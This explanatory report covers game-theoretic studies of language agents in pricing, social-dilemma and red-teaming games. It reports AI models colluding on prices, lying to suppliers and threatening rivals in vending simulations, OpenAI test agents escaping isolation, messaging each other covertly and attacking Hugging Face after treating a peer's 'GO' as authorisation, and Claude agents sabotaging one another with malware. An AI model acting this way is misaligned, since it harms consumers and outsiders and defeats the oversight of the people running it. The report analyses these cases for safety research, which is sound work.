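Bichler and colleagues show that the software around a language model can greatly change the prices it sets. They used the strict Bertrand market, in which the seller with the lowest price makes all the sales. In one set-up, the model received a list of recent prices, including its rival's, and set a new price every round. In another, it received a summary of its own results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, assigned a probability to each possible price. A program then drew the actual prices from those probabilities. When both sellers used the first set-up, consumers kept 15 per cent of the available surplus. When both used the second, prices fell close to cost and consumers kept 95 per cent. The first set-up ran for 300 rounds and the second for 2,000, but prices in the second fell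 early.

Further tests, in a market where the products differ, suggest that the information agents receive matters more than the form of their answer. Agents that gave probabilities still charged high prices when they saw the raw history. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the history with a summary, cut the excess over the one-shot equilibrium price by roughly half. The size of these effects is uncertain because each variant was run only five times and the results varied widely. But an auditor who examined only the model and its prompt would miss a large part of what determines the price.

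Equilibrium analysis predicted the behaviour of ordinary learning algorithms much better. Bichler and colleagues paired seven of them with one another in the strict market, and after ten million rounds 25 of the 28 pairings had ended at competitive prices. One of the seven was PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that maximises reward over time, so maximising profit over time does not in itself lead to high prices.

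Three language agents with the raw price history repeatedly returned to a high price and then undercut it, and their market price averaged 0.26 over the final 100 rounds. Four such agents also failed to hold a high price at first, but from round 74 they all stayed at the ceiling of 0.36. Competitive prices would have been about 0.11. Each result comes from a single run, so comparing them neither supports nor contradicts the expectation that collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers.

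A stable high price is not necessarily an equilibrium either. In one run, an agent with the raw history posted the ceiling price in each of the last 100 rounds. Its rival matched that price in two thirds of those rounds and went one step lower in the rest, which gave the rival 66 per cent of the profit. The first agent never punished the undercutting. Whether it could have earned more depends on how its rival would have reacted to lower prices, and Bichler and colleagues did not test such deviations. They therefore call these patterns price regimes and do not claim that they are equilibria.

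Language agents that can communicate don't always collude. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a ten-round market with three sellers, a cost of 10 and an open channel for messages. They counted a run as collusive if prices rose over the rounds or the sale price stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with a plain prompt, none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and three of five when the prompt added a patient, reward-seeking persona. The difference between the last two groups is only suggestive, because if the persona had no effect, all three of their collusive runs would still fall in the persona group one time in twelve. The forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, however, describes cartels among models from every major developer in simulated auctions with an optional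 chat channel. Its prompts told each agent that profit was its only goal, which may have discouraged the agents from considering anything else.

### An alliance over a cheap computer

Huang and colleagues also studied a queue in which two agents could ally to exclude a third. Agents A, B and C each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage to run on one shared computer. Hours after the first 20 cost five times as much. An agent that finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue and go to the back itself. In four of six trials, A did this after its first stage, always to help C. When the move was free, A and C tended to take turns and use up all 20 cheaper hours, and B could not finish its job.

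In some of these trials, A noted that helping C would not change its own profit but would unsettle its competitors. When two actions tie for a player's highest payoff, both are best responses, and equilibrium analysis does not predict which one the player will choose. Here, A's choice determined whether B got anything done.

The alliance did, however, let two agents finish, although it shut out the third. If the agents had kept to the original order, their three first stages would have used 18 of the cheap hours. Each agent would then have had $500 left for a second stage that cost $600 at the higher rate, so none could have finished. A fee of $80 per move shortened the alliance and reduced the number of runs in which two agents monopolised the cheap hours.

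### Changes that leave the equilibrium alone

Another way to test equilibrium analysis is to change something that should not affect behaviour. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change any best response, and neither does translating the rules into another language. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tested both changes on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*.

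In one experiment, language models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. As the stakes fell, GPT-4o defected more and Mistral Large defected less. The payoffs were penalties, and when they were small and the instructions were in Vietnamese, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have misread the task and tried to increase its penalties. An analyst who saw only its moves could mistake this error for a strategic choice.

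Huynh and colleagues also had three agents play a public goods game. In each round, an agent could pay 10 into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by r and split equally among the three. A contributor therefore got back 10r/3 of its own 10, or about 3.67, 6.67 and 9.67 for the r values of 1.1, 2 and 2.9 that they used. Contributing always left the contributor worse off, although the group gained. The agents knew there would be ten rounds, so in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium nobody ever contributes.

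The agents began by contributing roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the time and gave less as the game went on. They also contributed more when r was higher and the sacrifice smaller. As is often the case with human players, the equilibrium describes their behaviour fairly well at the end of these games but badly at the beginning. When the prompt gave the agents a selfish persona, contributions dropped to between zero and about 2 per cent. With a cooperative persona, GPT-4o contributed far more in English than in Vietnamese. These models are now old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to language or scale. The method still applies to newer models, because any change in behaviour under such a test must come from something other than the payoffs.

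### Regret

Research on learning in games often measures agents by their regret. This is the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by repeating the best single action in every round, if its opponents had made the same moves. If a_t is the agent's action in round t, b_t is what the opponents did, and u is the payoff, regret after T rounds is

R_T = max over a of Σ u(a, b_t) − Σ u(a_t, b_t).

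An agent is a no-regret learner if its average regret, R_T/T, shrinks towards zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regret is at most ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium.

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) tested language models on problems where they could see after each round what every action would have earned. Their regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds for a large portion of the payoff sequences, including some that changed arbitrarily. It also grew this slowly in repeated games, where the models' long-run behaviour approached equilibria.

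Low regret is not always desirable outside zero-sum games. Two players who cooperate for ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma earn 30 each. Each has a regret of 20, because constant defection would have earned 50 on the assumption that the partner kept cooperating anyway. Every act of cooperation adds at least 1 to a player's regret against constant defection, so a no-regret learner ends up defecting in nearly every round.

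In a pricing game, the same property can protect consumers. Two sellers who share the monopoly profit each have a regret of about half that profit per round, because either could have taken the whole market by undercutting the other. But Bichler and colleagues point out that sellers can have no ordinary regret and still keep prices high if they vary their prices in a coordinated way. Under a stricter measure, swap regret, an agent has regret if it could have gained by replacing one of its prices with another every time it used that price. If two sellers have no swap regret in the strict Bertrand market, each earns on average no more than the margin of a single price step.

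An agent can also compete without satisfying any such guarantee. Bichler and colleagues built a simple program that imitates the agents that set prices probabilistically. The program reproduces those agents' low prices, but its regret grows in proportion to time against some sequences of rival prices.

### The theorem on "reasonably reasoning" agents

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) asks whether agents will reach an equilibrium without special training. Kang calls an agent "reasonably reasoning" if it revises its beliefs about the other players' strategies by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. The agent's plan for the rest of the game must also eventually become nearly a best response to those beliefs, at least in the situations that arise.

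Because language models choose partly at random, Kang assumes that the agent draws one hypothesis about its opponent's strategy, with a probability equal to its current belief in it, and plays a best response to that hypothesis. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the agent's expected payoff is lower than that of an exact best response to all its beliefs by at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. This bound approaches zero as the agent becomes sure of its opponent's strategy. It is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18 if the agent gives one strategy a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and about 0.02 at 0.99 and 0.01.

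For agents that follow this rule, the result needs these assumptions:

1. The game has no fixed end, the players discount later payoffs, and everyone sees all past actions.
2. At least one player can do as well with a single predictable action, to which the others best-respond, as the others could hold it to by trying to minimise its payoff.
3. Each agent chooses among finitely many hypotheses about its opponents, and the true strategy is one of them.
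4. Experience eventually rules out every hypothesis that would call for a different plan.
5. The agent carries out the plan it has selected.

Under these assumptions, for any ε above zero, there is with probability 1 a round after which the expected course of play stays within ε of the expected course in some ε-equilibrium of the remaining game. Kang proves a similar result for agents that must learn their own payoffs from noisy private observations, under further assumptions about how they learn them.

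The second assumption excludes rock-paper-scissors. It also excludes the two-route security game, because each side does worse if it is predictable. Many contests between attackers and defenders have the same structure.

The third assumption is hard to satisfy with language agents because the hypothesis has to describe the opponent's complete rule, including how it learns and replans. A short list of hypotheses might cover a program that copies its opponent's last move, but not an agent that can write any message and revise its plan after reading the reply.

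Kang tested the idea with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five repeated games. Each game ran for at least 200 rounds, after which another round followed with probability 0.75. The copies could not communicate. In the first condition, the model named an action directly, with its usual reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted its opponent's next move and then responded. In the third, it picked the opponent's likely strategy from a list, and a planning procedure simulated several replies and chose the best. The table gives the share of rounds 190 to 200 in which play fitted each description, averaged over 20 runs of each game.

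| Play in rounds 190–200 | Direct answer | Predict, then respond | Infer and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits any of the equilibria considered | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% | 100% |
| Follows a cooperative plan named in the prompt | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Follows the named plan, with payoffs unknown | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The standard in the first row is easy to meet. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count as success. In the second row, the prompt described one cooperative plan and told each agent to expect the other to follow it. This largely removed the problem of selecting an equilibrium, but the first two methods still failed completely. Kang also proved that agents that look only one move ahead can approach an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

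For the successful agents, the experimenter supplied the list of strategies and made sure that experience would be enough to distinguish them, and the planning procedure worked out the best response. The results are therefore stronger evidence that this combination of model and software satisfies the assumptions than that an ordinary agent does so by itself. No condition let Qwen reason freely and then act.

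The theorem does not apply to most of the other experiments. Some of Bichler and colleagues' agents could not see their rivals' prices, and Huynh and colleagues' games had a known last round. Anthropic's agents could exchange free-form messages, which no short list of strategies covers. Where the theorem applies, it does not limit how long agents take to reach an equilibrium or determine which one they reach. Two sellers who keep the monopoly price by threatening a price war meet the theorem's definition of success, and so do two who charge cost.

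## What happens when language agents are trained in each other's company?

Most of the agents in those experiments kept the same weights throughout. Training changes the weights, so it can also change which equilibrium a group of agents reaches. The difficult cases are social dilemmas, games in which individual and shared interests conflict as they do in the prisoner's dilemma.

The simplest method is independent learning. Each agent uses the policy-gradient method to increase its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment.

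### Why independent learners stop cooperating

Suppose a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma once. It cooperates with probability p, and its partner cooperates with probability q. With the payoffs used earlier, the learner's expected payoff is

V = 3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The gradient with respect to p is 3q − 5q − (1 − q) = −(1 + q). This is negative for every q, so each step of training makes the learner cooperate less. The pull towards defection is strongest, at −2, when the partner always cooperates. Training a language model changes p indirectly, by adjusting the model's weights. With the usual logistic formula for p, the gradient is multiplied by p(1 − p), which slows learning when p is near 0 or 1 but never reverses its direction.

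In a repeated game, cooperating now can make the partner more cooperative later. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability c after the learner has cooperated and with probability d after it has defected. Cooperating costs the learner 1 + q in the current round, and raises the chance that the partner cooperates in the next round by c − d. The partner's cooperation is worth 3 to a learner that cooperates in that next round and 4 to one that defects, or 4 − p on average. If δ is again the discount factor, the net gain from cooperating is

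δ(c − d)(4 − p) − (1 + q).

If the partner ignores what the learner does, c equals d and the learner should defect, as in the one-round game. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, c − d is 1, and a learner in a fully cooperative pair should keep cooperating when δ is greater than 2/3.

As in the two-route game, each learner's best choice can change as its partner trains, because whether it should cooperate depends on c − d and the partner's training keeps changing c and d. An independent learner doesn't account for these changes and estimates its gradient from games against the partner's current policy. If each model's moves initially depend little on the other's, both learn to defect before either would gain from reciprocating.

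It was not obvious that language models would follow this pattern. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) called it unclear whether findings from multi-agent reinforcement learning applied to them, because they learn mainly by predicting text and have no explicit objective. They might also have picked up cooperative habits from human writing and kept them through further training.

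In later experiments, those habits did not last. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on three two-player games using GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each play of a game by comparing it with other plays of the same game. One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B to make the models less likely to recognise it. In another, the players divided hats, books and balls that each might value differently.

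The third game, Trust-and-Split, added conversation. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and ten coins are on offer. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then say at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten between them, they share the coins in proportion to their demands. They earn the most over many rounds if they are honest about their hands and let the winner take all ten coins, which gives each player an average of 50 per round.

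Every model became greedy in every game. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands and then both demanded all the coins, so each got five coins per round, worth 27.5 on average. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports the same result on a smaller scale. Two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, learned the repeated prisoner's dilemma independently and ended up defecting on each other in every run.

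### Rewarding agents for each other's success

An obvious remedy is to reward each agent for the group's total payoff. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, raising p changes the partner's payoff at the rate 4 − q. Adding this to the gradient of the learner's own payoff, −(1 + q), gives a total gradient of 3 − 2q. This is positive for every q from 0 to 1, so the learner learns to cooperate.

But the gradient is largest, at 3, when the partner always defects, so a learner with this reward is pushed hardest to cooperate with partners who exploit it. Piche and colleagues found this weakness in practice. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained on the summed reward earned 49.9 per round with each other, almost the maximum. When they met agents trained only on their own reward, they earned 17.5 and their partners earned 50.6. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered giving the summed reward to only one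 of two players, and found that in the resulting equilibrium that player cooperates and the other defects.

A moral reward changes the agent's objective differently. Behavioural economists use a model called *homo moralis*, in which an agent maximises (1 − κ) times its own payoff plus κ times the payoff it would get if the other player acted as it does. With the payoffs above, the agent cooperates in the one-round game whenever κ is above one half, even if it is certain that its partner will defect.

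*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) applied this model to GPT-4o. It calculated the best choices for a selfish agent and for a moral one in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on those choices as worked examples. The examples assumed one fixed set of beliefs about the partner, so GPT-4o did not train against a partner that adapts. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes that earlier studies of moral alignment found that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but, like summed rewards, may leave a model easier for self-interested agents to exploit.

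### Shaping what the other agent learns

In opponent shaping, an agent keeps its own reward but takes into account that its partner is learning. The best-known method is LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers in the two agents' policies, V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs, and η the size of the partner's learning step. An independent learner chooses θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA chooses θ₁ to increase

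V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η ∂V₂/∂θ₂),

which is the agent's payoff after its partner's next step. That step depends on θ₁, and LOLA differentiates through it.

Shaping does not help in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. If the players adjust their probabilities directly, the partner's next step lowers q by η(1 + p), which reduces the agent's payoff by η(4 − p)(1 + p). The agent can make this loss smaller by lowering p, which gives it another reason to defect. In a repeated game, however, the agent can also adjust how it responds to its partner's earlier moves. By cooperating more often after cooperation than after defection, it can shift the partner's gradient towards cooperation. Small neural networks trained with LOLA learned tit-for-tat in this way.

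LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of weights. Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that it also requires knowing the partner's learning rule and considers only the immediate effect on the partner's learning. Their method, ShapeLLM, avoids LOLA's calculations by making the partner's training part of the game. The two agents play five games of 20 rounds, and the partner updates its weights after each game. The other agent, the shaper, updates only after all five, to increase its total reward over the 100 rounds. It can therefore accept a loss in an early game if this leads the partner to learn something useful to the shaper.

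When Gemma 2 2B learned to shape an independent learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96 points per round and its partner earned 0.10. The partner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point per round by always defecting, but its training kept it cooperating with an agent that almost always defected. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which each player can guarantee an average of 0 by choosing at random, the shaper won 0.99 points per round. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not produce this exploitation, so the extra information alone does not explain it.

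The same method can produce cooperation if the shaper has a different reward. Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that it earned the most from mutual cooperation, and left its partner's payoffs unchanged. Every run then reached mutual cooperation, and the partner earned 2.86 per round.

The experiments used one small model that chose each action with a single token, and they depended on the partner learning between games. A deployed model whose weights stay fixed is not vulnerable in this way during a conversation, but it could become vulnerable if its developer later trains it on records of its interactions with other agents.

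### Advantage alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) proposed a less compute-intensive form of opponent shaping and showed that LOLA implicitly does the same thing. It tested the method on small networks, and Piche and colleagues adapted the method to language models.

An advantage measures how much better things went for an agent after a particular move than they go on average from the same situation. Let A_t be the learner's advantage in round t and B_t its partner's. An ordinary policy-gradient method makes the learner's action in round t more probable in proportion to A_t. Advantage alignment replaces A_t with

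A_t + βδB_t Σ δ^(t−k)A_k,

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds k. The objective is still the learner's own long-run reward. The extra term comes from assuming that the partner prefers actions it expects to pay well, and β measures how strong this preference is. If the learner reliably does its partner a favour after being treated well, the partner can expect to gain by treating it well.

Suppose the learner has recently done badly, so the sum is −2, and then takes an action that gives its partner an advantage of −3. The product is +6, so training reinforces the punishment. If the sum is +2 and the partner's advantage is +3, the product is again +6, and training reinforces the favour. Training needs access to the partner's advantages, but the finished agent does not.

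Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B this way, with eight runs for each game. The table shows what each kind of agent earned per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Training of the agent | With a partner trained on its own reward | With a partner trained on the summed reward | With a partner trained by advantage alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Summed reward | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
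| Advantage alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

We can treat this as a game between two owners, each of whom picks one of the three agents. It has an equilibrium in which both pick advantage alignment and another in which both pick the greedy agent. An owner who switches from the greedy agent to advantage alignment loses only 1.3 per round against greedy partners. If every partner uses one of these two agents, switching benefits the owner once about one in ten partners uses advantage alignment.

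The method also worked in the other games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents earned 2.96 per round with their own copies, close to full cooperation, and 1.0 without the extra term. In the game with hats, books and balls, they reached about 86 per cent of the maximum total payoff with their own copies. Against a partner that always demanded everything, they earned 82.0 and the partner earned 86.5. An agent that always cooperated earned 68.3 against the same partner, while the partner earned 141.7. Prompting an untrained model to reciprocate worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

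Piche and colleagues also froze an agent and trained a challenger against it, as Littman had done with his soccer programs. They first froze GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, at low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen challenger began to exploit it in Trust-and-Split, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock. A challenger trained against the advantage-alignment agents could not exploit them and learned to cooperate. This is good evidence that those agents are robust, though a different training method might still find a weakness.

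Two of the eight training runs failed and became greedy, which can't be seen from the averages alone. The table's average of 41.6, with a standard deviation of 8.5, is about what one would expect if six runs earned around 46 and two earned the greedy 27.5. The method also failed with another model, Olmo 3 7B. Piche and colleagues reused the settings they had chosen for Qwen, and in all three runs the model began to produce malformed text after roughly 400 steps.

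The gains did carry over to some unfamiliar partners, including unconditional cooperators, greedy agents and new learners. However, when two advantage-alignment agents met, they always came from the same training run. Agents trained separately by different companies might have learned different signals for cooperation and punishment, so the 41.6 may be too optimistic for them. The main experiments also tested each agent in the game it had learned, so they give no evidence that an agent that reciprocates over coins would do so when negotiating a contract.

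### Claude and the vending machines

Training at the leading laboratories is less well documented, but two cases suggest that it can have similar side effects. One involves Vending-Bench Arena, in which language models run competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs the simulation and instructs each model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance.

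Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in this simulation. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes that the behaviour then disappeared.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the testers' own report, gives a more qualified account. It found none of the deception or power-seeking that earlier Claude models had shown. Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than those models had. It also earned much less, partly because it dealt less well with hostile agents. Removing the training seems to have reduced misconduct but also made the model easier to exploit.

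These results compare whole models, which may differ in much more than one part of their training. Anthropic's explanation is plausible because it knows what it changed, but the published scores can't show whether that change caused the improvement. The improvement also didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published less than two weeks later, described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers. Neither report establishes whether Anthropic had restored the omitted training.

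These results show that some versions of Claude will lie to competitors and suppliers when the instructions emphasise profit alone. They do not measure how often Claude would lie in an ordinary business, because a model told to do whatever it takes may treat misconduct as part of a game.

### OpenAI's subagents

The other case involves training agents to cooperate. OpenAI trains its leading models to hand parts of a task to subagents and exchange messages with them through a collaboration tool. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them managed to exchange messages through a shared software store.

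OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the unauthorised communication to multi-agent training. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training occasionally left notes for one another in shared systems even without the collaboration tool, and training then reinforced this behaviour. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during one training run, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

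Anderson makes a stronger claim, that OpenAI believes subagent training played an important role in making agents defer to one another. OpenAI's two accounts say that agents adopted one another's goals and did not consistently distrust them, but they link the training more directly to communication than to deference. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evaluation group METR mentions a researcher's suggestion that training to collaborate might explain why agents treated requests from others as instructions, but this question was outside the investigation's scope.

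In the records, some agents deferred to another agent or to the group. One agent stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Others, including one that reasoned, "We should obey collective," ran experiments because the results might help the group, even though this would probably ruin their own chances of completing their tasks.

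Deference was only part of the explanation. METR used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The reasons, of which an agent could give several, included getting information about the program that scored their tasks or access to it (97 agents), carrying out an assignment from another agent (25) and helping their peers (21). METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI had also trained the main model involved to be persistent, and many of its tasks appear to have been impossible. Collaboration training probably made the attack easier to organise, but the agents had other reasons for carrying it out.

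The lack of free-riding is still surprising from the standpoint of independent learning. Each agent had its own task, so the formula above would lead it to use what others shared while contributing little, but METR noticed no such behaviour. Subagents may learn in settings where helping another agent nearly always helps with the task, and then keep helping in settings where it does not. This would resemble the weakness of the agents trained on summed rewards, which kept cooperating with greedy partners. OpenAI's reports do not describe the rewards it uses for subagents, so this remains a hypothesis.

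### Exploitation, conflict and collusion

OpenAI's response to the incident includes new training to make models distrust unauthorised instructions. Anthropic had already tried to make Claude resist adversarial agents, and concluded that this contributed to Claude's misconduct. The aims differ, since a model can learn to check who is entitled to instruct it without learning to treat every competitor as an enemy. But Anderson warns that training agents to resist exploitation may attach them more firmly to their current goal and so make them less corrigible (less willing to let authorised people correct or stop them).

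Strong attachment to a goal can also lead to conflict. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic told several Claude agents to convert the same codebase into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some used self-replicating malware. Rewarding agents for their individual contributions to a joint task might prevent some of this conflict, but Anderson expects it to encourage free-riding, false claims of credit and attempts to hide useful work from one another.

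Advantage alignment balances the risks of exploitation and conflict better than the other methods here, because its agents cooperate with cooperative partners and retaliate against greedy ones. But the same behaviour can sustain a cartel, as the threat of a price war does in the repeated pricing game. Customers are not players, so their losses do not appear in either seller's reward. An agent that has learned to reciprocate in the prisoner's dilemma might therefore collude if its owner asks it to set prices.

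Training could penalise harm to outsiders, but only where the developer can measure the harm. Anderson thinks adding a second language model to look for misconduct is not enough as long as the misconduct still earns a high reward, because the agents then have an incentive to hide it. Developers can at least test for all three failures together by putting the same trained agent in a negotiation with a greedy partner, a shared task with conflicting instructions, and a market where cooperation would raise prices. Piche and colleagues tested for exploitation and for cooperation between two players, but none of their games included a third party who could lose from that cooperation.

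## What does an attacker–defender equilibrium guarantee, and can training reach it?

Piche and colleagues' agents could gain by cooperating, but an attacker and the model it attacks usually cannot. Researchers therefore treat their contest as a zero-sum game, in which an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player a minimum expected payoff against any opponent. Jaques's proposal to train the two together relies on this property. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) turned the proposal into a training method called Self-RedTeam and proved a theorem about the defender it would produce at equilibrium.

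In this game, the attacker writes a prompt and the defender replies. A judge model scores the exchange between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1, and a safe reply scores 0 or more, depending on how helpful it is. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it.

Their Theorem 1 states that if the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every prompt scores at least 0 and is therefore safe. This includes prompts that the attacker never sends.

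### The proof and its premises

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the two policies are in equilibrium, but one prompt still draws an unsafe reply.

1. The attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender's average score would be −1.
2. In equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by switching, so the defender's average score must already be −1.
3. The defender could refuse every request, and its average score would be at least 0.
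4. The defender would therefore gain by switching, so the policies were not in equilibrium after all.

The argument needs three premises:

1. A refusal scores at least 0 on every prompt, and the defender is free to refuse everything.
2. The judge is right about which replies are unsafe.
3. The attacker may send any prompt, as often as it likes.

If the judge scores a harmful reply as safe, the theorem still holds for the judge's scores but no longer implies safety. Training may not expose the error, because the attacker gets no reward for harm that the judge misses. Liu and colleagues trained with a classifier called WildGuard as the judge and also found improvements with judges not used in training, so the defender had not merely learned to exploit WildGuard's errors. But the theorem covers every prompt, so it implies safety only if the judge is always right.

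The third premise determines which attacks the theorem covers. A game with one prompt and one reply excludes an attacker who builds up to a request over a long conversation, or who hides instructions in a web page that the defender reads through a tool. Self-RedTeam restricts the attacker further by having it rewrite a seed request from a fixed collection and rewarding it for keeping a harmful request harmful and a harmless one harmless.

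### The rewards used in training

The first premise depends on how the designers score a refusal. In training, the defender gains r_harm for a harmless reply and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It also gains r_refusal for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses r_refusal for the opposite. Together these give the following scores:

| | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
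|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | r_harm + r_refusal | r_harm − r_refusal | −r_harm − r_refusal |
| Harmless prompt | r_harm − r_refusal | r_harm + r_refusal | −r_harm + r_refusal |

Refusing a harmless request scores r_harm − r_refusal, so the premise holds only if r_harm is at least as large as r_refusal. If r_harm were 1 and r_refusal were 2, refusing a harmless request would score −1 and answering it harmfully would score +1, so a score above 0 would no longer mean that the reply was safe.

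Two further rewards, for following the required format and for preserving the character of the seed, are not zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat them as constraints on the policies that each side may use, and state that Theorem 1 then applies "verbatim". But the proof uses an attacker that switches to always sending one harmful prompt and a defender that switches to refusing everything. The constraints forbid both switches, because the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts and the defender must not refuse them.

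The proof can be repaired by having the attacker send the troublesome prompt only when its seed is of the matching kind, and having the defender switch to refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones safely. But the repaired proof must assume that the defender can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and has a safe answer to every harmless one. This is a stronger assumption than being able to refuse everything, which any model can do.

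### When replies are random

Theorem 1 treats the defender as if it had a single reply to each prompt, but language models usually choose their replies partly at random. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that for such models the theorem guarantees only an average score of at least 0 on each prompt. Individual replies can still be unsafe if others score high enough to offset them.

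To see how often, let p be the probability of an unsafe reply to some prompt, q the highest score that a safe reply can get, and v the value of the game. The expected score on that prompt is at most

−p + (1 − p)q = q − p(1 + q).

In equilibrium the expected score on every prompt is at least v, because otherwise the attacker would gain by sending the worse prompt every time. So q − p(1 + q) ≥ v, which gives

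p ≤ (q − v)/(1 + q).

If q = 1 and v = 0, the defender could give an unsafe reply up to half the time. If q = 1 and v = 0.8, the limit is 10 per cent, and an attacker who sends the same prompt ten times would have up to a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one unsafe reply. If no safe reply scores above a refusal, q and v are both 0, and so is p. Unsafe replies are possible because the score rewards helpfulness, so a very good answer can offset a harmful one.

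The limit of one half can actually occur. Suppose that there are only two prompts, with these scores for the defender:

| | Refusal | Careful answer | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I make a nerve agent? | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix? | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the attacker always asks about the nerve agent and the defender always refuses. If asked about cleaning products, the defender would give a careful answer or harmful instructions with equal probability. Its expected score on that question is 0, so the attacker gains nothing by asking it instead. The defender gains nothing by improving its answer, because the attacker never asks that question. However, members of the public who ask about cleaning products get harmful instructions half the time.

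Training will also stop short of an exact equilibrium. At an ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. The defender would score at least 0 by refusing everything, so its average score is at least −ε. The attacker can lower this score by at most another ε by always sending one particular prompt. The defender's expected score on each prompt is therefore guaranteed only to be at least −2ε.

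If the value of the game is v, the same argument gives a minimum of v − 2ε, and the limit on unsafe replies becomes (q − v + 2ε)/(1 + q). With q = 1 and v = 0.8, this limit rises from 10 per cent at ε = 0 to 20 per cent at ε = 0.1.

### Defenders that refuse everything

The two-prompt game has other equilibria. If the attacker asks only about the nerve agent, a defender that refuses both questions is in equilibrium, and so is one that refuses that question and answers the other carefully. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that, more generally, the equilibria of the game in Theorem 1 range from a defender that refuses everything to one that gives the best safe reply to every prompt. All of them have the same value, as in any zero-sum game, so the score at equilibrium does not show whether a defender is useful.

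The rewards that Liu and colleagues used in training largely solve this problem, at least in theory. A defender that refuses everything loses 2 × r_refusal when the attacker switches from harmful prompts to harmless ones, so refusing everything is no longer an equilibrium. The correct kind of reply earns the maximum score, r_harm + r_refusal, on every prompt. If some available policy always gives the correct kind of reply, the value of the game equals that maximum. An equilibrium defender must then score the maximum on every prompt, so it must give the correct kind of reply with probability 1.

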